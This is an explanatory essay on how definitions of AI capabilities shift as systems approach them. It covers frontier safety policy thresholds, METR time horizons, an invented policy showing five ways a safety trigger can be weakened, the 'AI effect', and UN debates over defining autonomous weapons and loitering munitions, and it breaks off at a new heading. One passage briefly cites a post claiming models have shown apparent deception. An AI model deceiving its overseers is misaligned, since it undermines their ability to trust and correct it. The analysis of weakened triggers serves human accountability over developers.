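# How Definitions of AI Capabilities Change as the Capabilities Arrive

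## What a capability definition is and how it can change

A capability definition is a statement of what a system must be able to do for a term such as "autonomous" or "generally intelligent" to apply to it. Engineers, legislators and companies often write these definitions years before any machine meets them. Some only settle how people use a word. Others are part of a law, a contract or a company policy, and a system that meets one of these creates a duty for somebody, such as filing a report or holding back a product. The point at which the duty arises is called the trigger.

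Definitional drift is a change in a capability definition, or in how people apply it, as systems approach or meet the definition. The term does not imply bad faith. An author may revise a definition because the first version was poor or because keeping it has become inconvenient, and the revised text can look the same in both cases.

### Capability, definition, test and response

In disputes over whether a machine "can" do something, people tend to confuse four things: the capability they care about, the definition of that capability, the test evaluators use to decide whether a system meets the definition, and the response required if it does.

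Biological and chemical weapons are a clear example of this separation. The concern is whether an AI model could let someone without expertise build a weapon capable of mass killing. In one definition, from the Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. The notes suggest a chance above 10%, for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Evaluators cannot test this directly, because recruits would have to make and release real weapons. Instead, they can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a less dangerous organism or, far more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. If a model has this capability, the primer proposes that the developer release it only where determined users would reliably fail to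 extract the advice, and guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft by terrorists.

The questions in this example are a proxy, a measurable substitute for the capability. They are much easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a useful adviser, though passing doesn't guarantee that a model would be useful.

Social scientists have long made similar distinctions when measuring things like democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to AI, separating the loose cluster of meanings around a concept, the explicit definition, the instruments of measurement and the resulting scores. People can then debate whether the definition captures what they meant separately from whether the test measures what the definition describes. Wallach and colleagues think this affects who can take part,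 because policymakers and ordinary users can judge a definition in words but will struggle to find the same choices in a scoring script.

AI researchers often leave unclear how a capability, its definition and the test for it are related. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard tests) from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the capability the test is named for. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Still, papers often give little evidence that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark means the system reasons.

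The worked example below resembles a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the system's probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The duration at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

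A two-hour horizon applies to the kinds of tasks tested, not to everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on them had little prior knowledge of the project. The 50% success rate describes tasks of a given length as a group, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

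### If-then commitments and frontier safety policies

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can sign the same text. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never appear can expect to do little beyond some testing. AI companies have put such promises into frontier safety policies, which are published rules that link the capabilities of their strongest models to safeguards. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous capability that triggers the safeguards in such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and all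 twelve provided for their own revision. The two most relevant here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose first version appeared in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Both companies separate the definition of a capability from the response to it. OpenAI's main table has separate columns for threshold, risk and safeguards, and Anthropic lists its thresholds alongside its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. The tests for whether a model has passed a threshold are much less settled. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies with "indicative thresholds" and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will be decisive. This may well be honest, given how quickly tests go out of date, but it means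 that what triggers a response in practice can change while the published wording stays the same. Legislation does not necessarily prevent this. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use, which leaves the choice of definition to the developer.

### An invented policy and five ways to change it

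In an invented example, a company worries about AI systems that can carry out substantial technical work unsupervised, so it publishes this rule: if a model succeeds at 50% or more of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company will store the model under its strictest security and obtain an outside review before release. On the test, which has 100 software tasks, the company's new model completes 55 and last year's model completed 35. Under the rule as written, these requirements apply to the new model but not to the old one.

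The numbers are realistic. Anthropic once used a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to the policy's public update log (Anthropic, 2026). If the tasks are spread evenly between two and eight hours on a logarithmic scale, a score of 55% corresponds to a 50% time horizon a little above four hours. Real systems have passed that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

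The company can now alter its rule in five ways. The model stays the same throughout.

| Change | What the company alters | Does the duty apply to the new model? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Yes | Strictest security and outside review |
| Raised bar | 50% becomes 70% | No | Nothing |
| Lowered bar | 50% becomes 30% | Yes, and to last year's model too | Both measures, for two models |
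| Added condition | Success counts only at or below the expert's cost | No, if the model costs more | Nothing |
| Replaced test | Same wording, 100 new tasks, of which the model completes 42 | No | Nothing |
| Changed response | Same definition and test, but no outside review | Yes | Strictest security only |

A **raised bar** can keep the same number if the company asks for longer tasks or shifts the burden of proof. With 100 tasks, a score of 55% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the model's true success rate plausibly lies between 45% and 65%. The company would have to act on this result if its duty applies whenever it cannot rule out a rate of 50%, but not if its duty applies only once the evidence establishes that rate, even though the definition's wording is unchanged. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, acting when it cannot rule a capability out, in *Responding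 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in a forthcoming model.

A company can also delete a trigger, which has the same effect as setting a threshold that no model can reach. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, saying the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm.

A **lowered bar** brings last year's model under the rule, perhaps after it has been on the market for months. The new model's position is unchanged because it had already met the definition. Unless the company says whether the new wording applies to models already released, nobody will know what the company must do about them.

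An **added condition** narrows a definition if it follows "and", and widens it if it follows "or". The cost condition in the table follows "and". It is reasonable to include one, since a capability that nobody can afford is less of a threat. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research (AI that does or greatly speeds up the building of better AI) also includes a cost condition. But a cost condition makes the trigger depend on prices as well as capabilities, so if computing gets cheaper, the duty can start to apply to a model whose capabilities have not changed.

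A **replaced test** is the hardest change to judge from outside, because evaluators often have good reasons for it. Tests saturate, meaning that systems score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recorded that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was close to saturation. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators then have to write new tasks, and two sets of tasks described as taking "two to eight hours" can differ considerably in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, outside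 a nearly flat stretch from two to 30 minutes, difficulty for the systems rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time people take. A set weighted towards eight-hour tasks should therefore produce lower scores than one weighted towards two-hour tasks. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

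So the fall from 55 to 42 in the invented case is ambiguous. The new tasks may be closer to the unsupervised work that originally worried the company, or the company may have picked tasks that its model happens to fail. Anthropic faced a mild version of this problem in 2024, when it replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with new autonomy tests. The old text left it unclear whether the change also required a formal amendment. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, but it was judging its own change, so an outsider would want to see the same model's results on both sets.

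A **changed response** leaves the definition alone, so strictly speaking it is not definitional drift. It is included here because it can weaken a promise just as much, and because readers who watch only the threshold will miss it. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to one of its security standards. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered, but the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. The thresholds that required the standard did not change, but a model past them would be protected against theft by fewer kinds of people.

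OpenAI, by contrast, allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. The original commitment allowed for this change, which seems better than rewriting the response after a model has met the definition. How much better depends on who checks that the conditions are met, which is initially OpenAI itself.

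Some edits don't fit into just one of the five kinds. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified a threshold that referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve, but the company explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. Anthropic regarded this as a clarification with no significant change of substance, though it made the threshold harder to meet for anyone who had relied on the easier reading.

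### Drift in both directions

Some definitions of AI capabilities get harder to meet over time, but not all do, contrary to what people who write about AI often assume. A sceptic who doubts that machines can reason has a motive to ask for more each time a machine meets the last definition, and so does a company that would have to adopt costly safeguards once a definition was met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a thought experiment in which people in 2020 had written down the AI behaviour that would justify a pause, such as apparent deception. It claims that models have since met, or nearly met, all of these imagined conditions, and that developers should therefore pause now. This is weak evidence that definitions have been made harder to meet, because nobody committed to those conditions and the post selects them with hindsight. The post does make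 a fair case for writing conditions down early.

Sellers, by contrast, have a motive to lower the threshold. In the invented example, the company's sales staff could define an "autonomous software engineer" as a system that completes 30% of the 100 tasks and advertise last year's model under that name, in the same week that its policy staff raise the safety trigger to 70% of the same tasks. Whether a party wants a higher or lower threshold depends on what happens when a system meets it, so the direction of a change is weak evidence of motive unless one knows those consequences.

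A change in either direction is easier for an outsider to catch when the definition has an official text. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, several with the changes marked, so a reader can compare them. A word like "reasoning" has no official text. Its definition can shift through many separate uses, and the only record of the earlier meaning is what people said a machine would have to do to qualify, before any machine had done it.

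## Why definitions change when a machine meets them, and when the change is justified

People who build AI systems have complained for more than fifty years that once a machine can do a task, everybody else stops counting the task as a sign of intelligence. This complaint is called the AI effect. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

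The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point around 1970. People usually misquote him as defining *artificial* intelligence as whatever hasn't been done yet, but in *CV*, a page on his website, he gives his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about the name of a research field, and fields do drop techniques once they become ordinary software. Tesler was talking about the concept of intelligence itself, and a change in that concept is more serious for anyone who has written it into a rule.

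Alan Turing expected the opposite, that the meaning of "thinking" would shift to include machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper behind the Turing test, he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and thought it absurd to settle it by polling people on how they use the words. But he predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

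It is not clear that Turing was right, even now. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a preregistered online study, asked 975 people to rate 26 entities, some of them AI systems. Participants rated the AI systems' agency, which includes planning and acting, between that of inanimate objects and ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The study also didn't test Turing's exact prediction, which was about what people would say, and people can say a computer is thinking without believing it has much of a mind.

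### When a proxy comes apart: chess

Chess is the standard example of the AI effect, and the people who changed their minds about it had a good reason. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess had long been considered the summit of human intellect, and skill at it a sign of general intelligence. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

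The winning method was much less revealing than that. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, because a typical master's game has 84 turns with about 38 legal moves each, which makes more than 10^130 possibilities. So it stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Faster computers and better ways of discarding hopeless lines let programs search deeper, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ensmenger concludes that this work produced little fundamental theory, and that as computers improved at chess, "increasingly no one much cared". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, complained in a book review on SWI-Prolog's website that programs playing at this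 level used many millions of times as much computing as a human player does.

Before machines could play chess well, almost everything known about chess skill came from human players. A person who plays well has had to learn, plan and concentrate, and can use those abilities elsewhere. A machine can get the same results through deep search, without those abilities. Chess may therefore have been a fair proxy for general ability in people but a bad one in machines, and nobody could be sure of this until a machine played well.

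In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted that a solution to chess would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or to restrict their concept of thinking further. Most people restricted the concept, which seems reasonable given that Deep Blue won largely by searching through huge numbers of positions.

Learning that a machine's method works only for chess is a reason to think less of the achievement, but learning merely that it has a method is not, since brains presumably have methods too. Turing noticed that people nevertheless stop being impressed when someone describes how a machine could do something, because any such method must be mechanical and so seems "rather base".

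### Cases that nobody foresaw: open texture

Definitions also change because cases arise that the people who wrote them never considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be an object to which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world settles whether it applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. The way English speakers have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

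Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that by agreeing on a height. Margalit's *Open Texture* explains that open texture can't be fixed this way because nobody can envisage all the situations in which a rule will have to apply. A word may be clear for centuries and then become unclear. "Mother" was clear while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology separated these roles, it became fruitless to ask which woman was the real mother.

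Shapiro and Roberts say that a presupposition has failed in examples like this, and "intelligent" fits the pattern well. Before computers, anyone who could play master-level chess could also hold a conversation and find the way home, so nobody had to say which of these abilities the word depended on.

When speakers meet a new case, they can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". They can also leave the question open for decades. They can't do that when the definition triggers an obligation in a contract or policy, because the company must either secure the model or not. Somebody has to decide whether the definition has been met, and it matters a good deal who does.

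Some philosophers would object that words for natural kinds are different, because science discovers what they refer to. Chemists once identified gold by the light it emits and now define it by atomic number, but intuitively the concept has stayed the same. If intelligence is like gold, a revised definition may simply reflect a discovery. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. This helps with triggers, because their purpose is usually known. If a rule exists to keep dangerous models from thieves, its writers can settle an unforeseen case by asking whether thieves could do harm with the model, without deciding what intelligence is.

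*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. These are also easy to confuse when people disagree about whether an AI model "plans". They may disagree because the word was never made for such a case, or because they don't know what goes on inside the model. More experiments would help only with the second kind of disagreement.

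Open texture shows why somebody must decide how a definition applies to an unforeseen case, but not why the decision should so often go against the machine, as it did among McCorduck's critics. It also doesn't justify changing a definition when the text plainly settles the matter. The invented policy described earlier applied to any model completing at least 50 of 100 tasks, so it already covers a model that scores 55.

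### Motive

Turing suspected that many objections to thinking machines came from a wish for people to remain superior. He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most and are inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Tesler explained his own saying similarly. He said people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

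Krašovec gives a different account. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they expect a machine that behaves intelligently to be aware. Because they are sure it isn't, they deny that it is intelligent. He would separate intelligence from self-awareness by defining it as the ability to make autonomous decisions that are efficient in relation to an environment one senses. Modern AI systems meet this definition, unlike older rule-following programs. It is a serious proposal, but he offers no experiment to show that people reason in this way. He also wrote his definition in 2025, when he already knew which systems had succeeded, so it too was set after the fact, though in the machine's favour.

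When a definition is part of a law, a contract or a safety policy, pride probably matters much less than the cost of safeguards. That cost gives even staff who don't consider themselves AI sceptics a reason to find the definition too loose.

### Two sets of experiments

Concepts can also shift in people who have no motive to shift them. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which Harvard students judged a long series of items one at a time. In most of the studies, students saw dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for one group but fell to 6% for the other, whose students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

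| Study | Students | Judgement | Share of clear instances | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is this dot blue? | 50% to 6% | 12.50 |
| 2 | 39 | Same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 50% to 6% | 21.74 |
| 3 | 91 | Same, with some students told to stay consistent and some also offered money | 50% to 6% | 21.98 (no instruction), 27.84 (told), 15.34 (told and offered money) |
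| 4 | 37 | Same, with a gradual or a sudden fall | 50% to 6% | 15.92 (gradual), 15.26 (sudden) |
| 5 | 22 | Same, with blue dots becoming commoner | 6% to 50% | −8.13 |
| 6 | 48 | Is this face a threat? | 50% to 6% | 4.84 |
| 7 | 84 | Should this research proposal go ahead? | 33% to 4% | 5.10 |

The coefficients come from a statistical model of the students' yes-or-no answers and roughly measure how far judgements drifted over the session compared with the group whose mix stayed constant. A positive coefficient means the concept widened, and a negative one means it narrowed. None of the 95% intervals includes zero, but the sizes of the coefficients can't be compared across different kinds of judgement. Within Study 3, telling students to be consistent did not reduce the drift. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced it but did not eliminate it.

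In Study 5, which is the closest to what happens with AI, blue dots became more common and students stopped counting as blue some borderline dots that they had accepted before. By analogy, as machines produce more behaviour that looks intelligent, people may stop accepting borderline examples as intelligent. But this is one study of 22 students, and Levari and colleagues did not repeat it with faces or proposals. The direction of the effect also seems to depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly of visual search, find the reverse at low prevalence, with people becoming more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare.

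Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford, tested self-regard more directly in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the design. The researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI arguably shares, such as using language and logic, and ten that seem distinctive of people, such as holding beliefs and having a sense of humour. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones. Then about 800 other people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

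Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect. The researchers had also predicted that participants would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential, but participants didn't. This effect is milder than Tesler's, since people did not discount the abilities machines had acquired. They were also rating what makes somebody human, not what makes something intelligent.

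Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. Other experiments found a different effect. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who interacted with AI agents that had social and emotional abilities came to see humans as *less* human. The contrast between agents and humans sharpened only when the agents had abilities incompatible with human ones.

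Neither set of experiments can show how a company or a legislature behaves, because the participants were individuals and almost nothing depended on their answers. An institution has a written definition that it can reread, several people who must agree to any change, and often a great deal of money at stake. Having a written text might keep the concept steadier than a student's memory could, but the financial stakes might also shift it much further than a run of purple dots did. Levari and colleagues suggest that organisations fighting a social problem may fail to notice their own success, because they judge each new case against conditions they have already improved. However, they tested no organisation, and came closest in Study 7, where students played the part of an ethics reviewer. The experiments do show that people can change a concept without meaning to, so a change in a definition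 does not prove that anybody wanted it.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts usually want to say more than this. Benanti, in *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox*, puts the accusation strongly: as soon as machines cross a boundary that people set for them, people decide retroactively that it was never a true yardstick. Written out as an argument, it needs something like these premises:

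1. Before any machine could do X, certain people said that X requires intelligence.
2. A machine now does X.
3. The same people deny that the machine is intelligent.
4. They have no reason for denying it except that they dislike the result.
5. Therefore their new criterion deserves no weight.

The first premise is often false, because many sceptics only said that no machine would ever do X. Turing listed examples of X, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Somebody who says that no machine will ever enjoy strawberries has not promised to call one intelligent if it does. If a machine does enjoy them, the sceptic's prediction was wrong and others should trust their next one less, but the sceptic has not changed a definition.

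The third premise requires the same people on both occasions. Benanti writes of what "we" decree, but that "we" may include people who never agreed with one another. Some critics have not changed their position at all. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, follows Ada Lovelace in the 1840s in holding that a computer can do all and only what people know how to instruct it to do, so its feats show human progress and not machine thought. This critic never accepted any task as a test of machine thought, and so had no test to revise. The position is consistent, but no performance by a machine could ever count against it.

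Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. The usual reply is that the early criterion was a poor one, and that people learned this from the machine's success. With chess, people had claimed that playing it requires thinking, and they dropped the claim when it turned out to be doubtful.

The trouble with this reply is that a sceptic can say "that was a poor criterion" after every success. The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, suggests a way to tell good uses of the reply from bad ones, taken from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which accounted for old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newtonian astronomers also saved their theory by adding something, an unseen planet, but they calculated where it should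 be, and observers found Neptune there. In the same way, a sceptic who drops one criterion should propose another that a machine could clearly meet or fail. The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks whose designers publish each version before machines can do well on it.

This standard is sensible, though a little generous. Designers can write each new version of a test after seeing what current machines fail at, so every version may be fair without any machine ever passing the series as a whole.

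Even where all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a person with a bad motive may still propose a good criterion. It is better to examine the revision itself.

### Four questions to ask of a revision

*Could the new criterion have been stated beforehand?* Nobody need actually have stated it, since people leave a great deal unsaid until something forces them to say it. In a seminar that gus1365199 describes, a student compared text-only online friends with AI companions and realised that the student and these friends had always expected to meet up if one of them travelled near the other. Nobody had put this into words, but a friend who came to town and didn't call would have caused hurt. People were already applying the criterion to each other before any machine failed it. In the invented policy, a condition about cost also passes this test because the company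 could have written it on the first day, but a set of new tasks chosen because the latest model fails them does not pass.

*Would people pass it?* Turing answered the objection that mathematics limits what machines can do by noting that people give wrong answers too often to be pleased when a machine does. Monin responds similarly to the complaint that AI is only mimicry and pattern matching, since people learn so much by imitation. Benanti imagines a demand that a system trained only on knowledge up to Newton's day should rediscover three centuries of physics unaided. No one has done that, so a critic who demands it of a machine is asking for more than ordinary intelligence. Safety triggers are about danger, not resemblance to people, so the question for them is whether a person who fell just short of the new criterion would still have worried the people who wrote the rule. If an expert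 who could do 55% of the tasks unsupervised would have worried them, raising the threshold to 70% needs further argument.

*Does it favour the reviser?* Lowering the bar can favour the reviser as easily as raising it, as with the invented company's sales staff. A revision that suits its author may still be correct. Restricting the concept of thinking after Deep Blue flattered human beings, but it was also reasonable. Still, outsiders should demand more evidence when the reviser has an interest in the result, and that interest is a reason to have somebody else decide. A revision that goes against its author's interests deserves more trust.

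*Is the result under the old wording still reported?* It was for chess. Everyone accepted that Deep Blue had won and argued only about what the win meant, so anyone who disagreed with the new view could keep the old one. Reporting the old result also takes little work. In the invented case, the company has already run both tests, so it can publish the 55 beside the 42 and explain why it prefers the new tasks. If it publishes only the 42, outsiders will think the model never came near the trigger.

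## Autonomy in weapons and the case of loitering munitions

Weapons could pick out their own targets decades before governments began to argue about what an autonomous weapon is. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. During an engagement it searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without input from an operator. More than twenty other states have adopted it.

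Anyone who drafts a definition of autonomous weapons already knows which existing weapons it would cover and which armed forces own them, whereas the chess criterion was proposed before any machine could meet it. Governments therefore have a reason to argue over single words, and they have done so since 2014 in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Most of the drafting has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts that decides by consensus, so one state can block a text.

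### What the definitions require

Most definitions share the idea that an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) traces this idea through twelve years of UN papers. Nobody in the UN group has disputed that engaging a target means attacking it, but members disagree about what selecting means and how much of the work a machine must do alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has influenced much of this wording.

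| Author and date | What a weapon must do to count | What decides cases |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2015 | Select and attack targets without human intervention | "Select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| Britain, 2018 (implied) | Both detect and select a target through reasoning of its own | The demand for reasoning |
| UN expert group, 2019 | Have autonomy in identifying, selecting or engaging a target | "Or" |
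| United States, 2023 | Select and engage targets, once activated, with no further intervention by an operator | "Can" and "further" |
| UN draft, May 2025 | Select and engage a target | "Select", which the chair took to include identifying |
| UN draft, June 2026 | Identify, select and engage a target, unless the attackers determined the specific target or group of targets | "Specific" |
| UN expert group, September 2026 | Be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result | "Capable of" |

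Britain told the group in 2018 that a Phalanx detects objects matching parameters its controller has set, but can't detect and select a target by its own reasoning. On this view, matching sensor data to a stored description doesn't count as selecting a target, regardless of the gun's speed or whether anyone is supervising it. The American definition, in Directive 3000.09, doesn't require the weapon to reason. It covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and that wording includes the Phalanx. A navy with the gun on its ships could therefore say it has no autonomous weapons under the British definition, but not under the American one.

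"Select" is hard to apply because people and machines each do part of the selecting. An operator might tell a weapon to find a certain type of armoured vehicle, and the weapon then searches an area for one. Such a weapon selects its target without human help if selecting means only finding the individual vehicle, as many weapons already do, but not if it includes choosing the type. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, dealt with this by adding that a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, a state could have excluded almost any weapon by arguing that the person who programmed it had helped select its targets.

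The choice between "or" and "and" matters just as much. The 2019 conclusion mentions autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target", so autonomy in one function might be enough for a weapon to be covered. Later drafts joined the functions with "and", which covers fewer weapons. Sari found that in 2025 the delegations who wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although its text plainly reads "or". They had misremembered it, but the error could be checked because there was an official text.

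Successive drafts dropped the word "identify" and then restored it. It was in the draft of August 2024, was optional by November ("identify and/or select"), and was gone by May 2025, when the chair argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some states objected that these are separate phases of targeting. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, proposed restoring the word, and it returned that September. The September draft also defined identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a stored profile. The December draft kept the word but dropped the definition.

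There is no agreement on how far adding the word "identify" narrows the definition. Sari counts five senses of the word in the group's debates. In the weakest, a weapon identifies something when its sensors pick it out from the background, which many guided weapons do. In the legal sense, identifying a target means classifying it as a lawful military objective, and a state could argue that no machine does that. The most common sense is the matching operation, but the group removed that definition, so governments are free to use another.

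### From radars to people

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that flies over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Israel Aerospace Industries began developing the Harpy, which some writers call the first loitering munition, in the 1980s. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists the Harpy's range as 200 kilometres and its endurance as nine hours. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck, and it flies to an area they have set. There it detects radio signals and compares them with a library of hostile radars. If one matches, it dives on the source without anyone having to confirm the strike.

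The American HARM missile also homes on radar signals, but Sari classifies it differently. A crew normally fires a HARM at a particular radar it has already identified, so its homing only improves its aim. The Harpy's crew knows what kind of radar it wants to destroy but not which one the munition will hit. The definition in the UN draft of June 2026 covers the Harpy but not the HARM, because the Harpy's attackers determine only a set of possible targets, rather than the specific target.

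The same weapon can also fall on either side of the line between the two. If a crew fires an unmodified homing missile with wider settings that let it lock on to any radar of a given type in a search area, it does what a Harpy does. Whether such a weapon selects its target depends on how people use it as well as on how it works.

Applying three of the definitions to particular weapons gives three different lists:

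| Weapon | What people settle | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2018 | UN draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM fired at a known radar | The individual target | No | No | No |
| Land mine | Where to lay it | Probably no | No | Probably no |
| Phalanx | What counts as a threat, and when to switch the gun on | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| Harpy | The search area and the types of radar | Yes | Probably no | Yes |
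| Munition that can find targets but asks for approval | Each strike, if the crew keeps the approval step | Disputed | Probably no | Disputed |

Mines are an odd case because they explode without any human decision at that moment. The usual argument for excluding them is that they only react to contact or proximity and don't compare possible targets. Mines also have their own protocol under the CCW, so they are still regulated if this definition excludes them.

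The approval step is the hardest case, and it has become common. Later versions of the Harpy show how it arose. The manufacturer developed a datalink so that an operator could designate targets remotely. In 2019 it unveiled the Mini Harpy, which carries both a radio receiver and cameras. According to one report in the catalogue, the Mini Harpy can attack fully autonomously when it homes on a radar, but a person guides it when it uses the cameras against targets that emit no signal. The same aircraft can therefore be an autonomous weapon or something close to a remotely piloted one, depending on the attack.

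The American directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which it describes as "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do. A munition whose software can recognise and attack a vehicle, but whose manual tells the operator to approve every strike, is therefore semi-autonomous by intention but autonomous by capability. Engineers who classify automated cars also rely on the role they intend for the human driver. With weapons, it makes a large difference whether the approval step is built into the hardware or is a setting that a crew under fire can switch off, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

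The targets have also changed. Of the 24 munitions in the catalogue, Watts and Bode list three as weapons against radars, eight against armoured vehicles and thirteen against people. A military radar can be identified by its signal and almost never serves another purpose. The ICRC calls things like radars, tanks and warships military objectives by nature, in contrast to objects that are military only for a time, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but returns to ordinary use before the strike. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering may no longer lawfully be attacked, yet may look to a sensor much like one who is fighting. Target matching that is tolerable against radars can therefore be dangerous against people, even where a definition treats both weapons alike.

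### A study of 24 munitions

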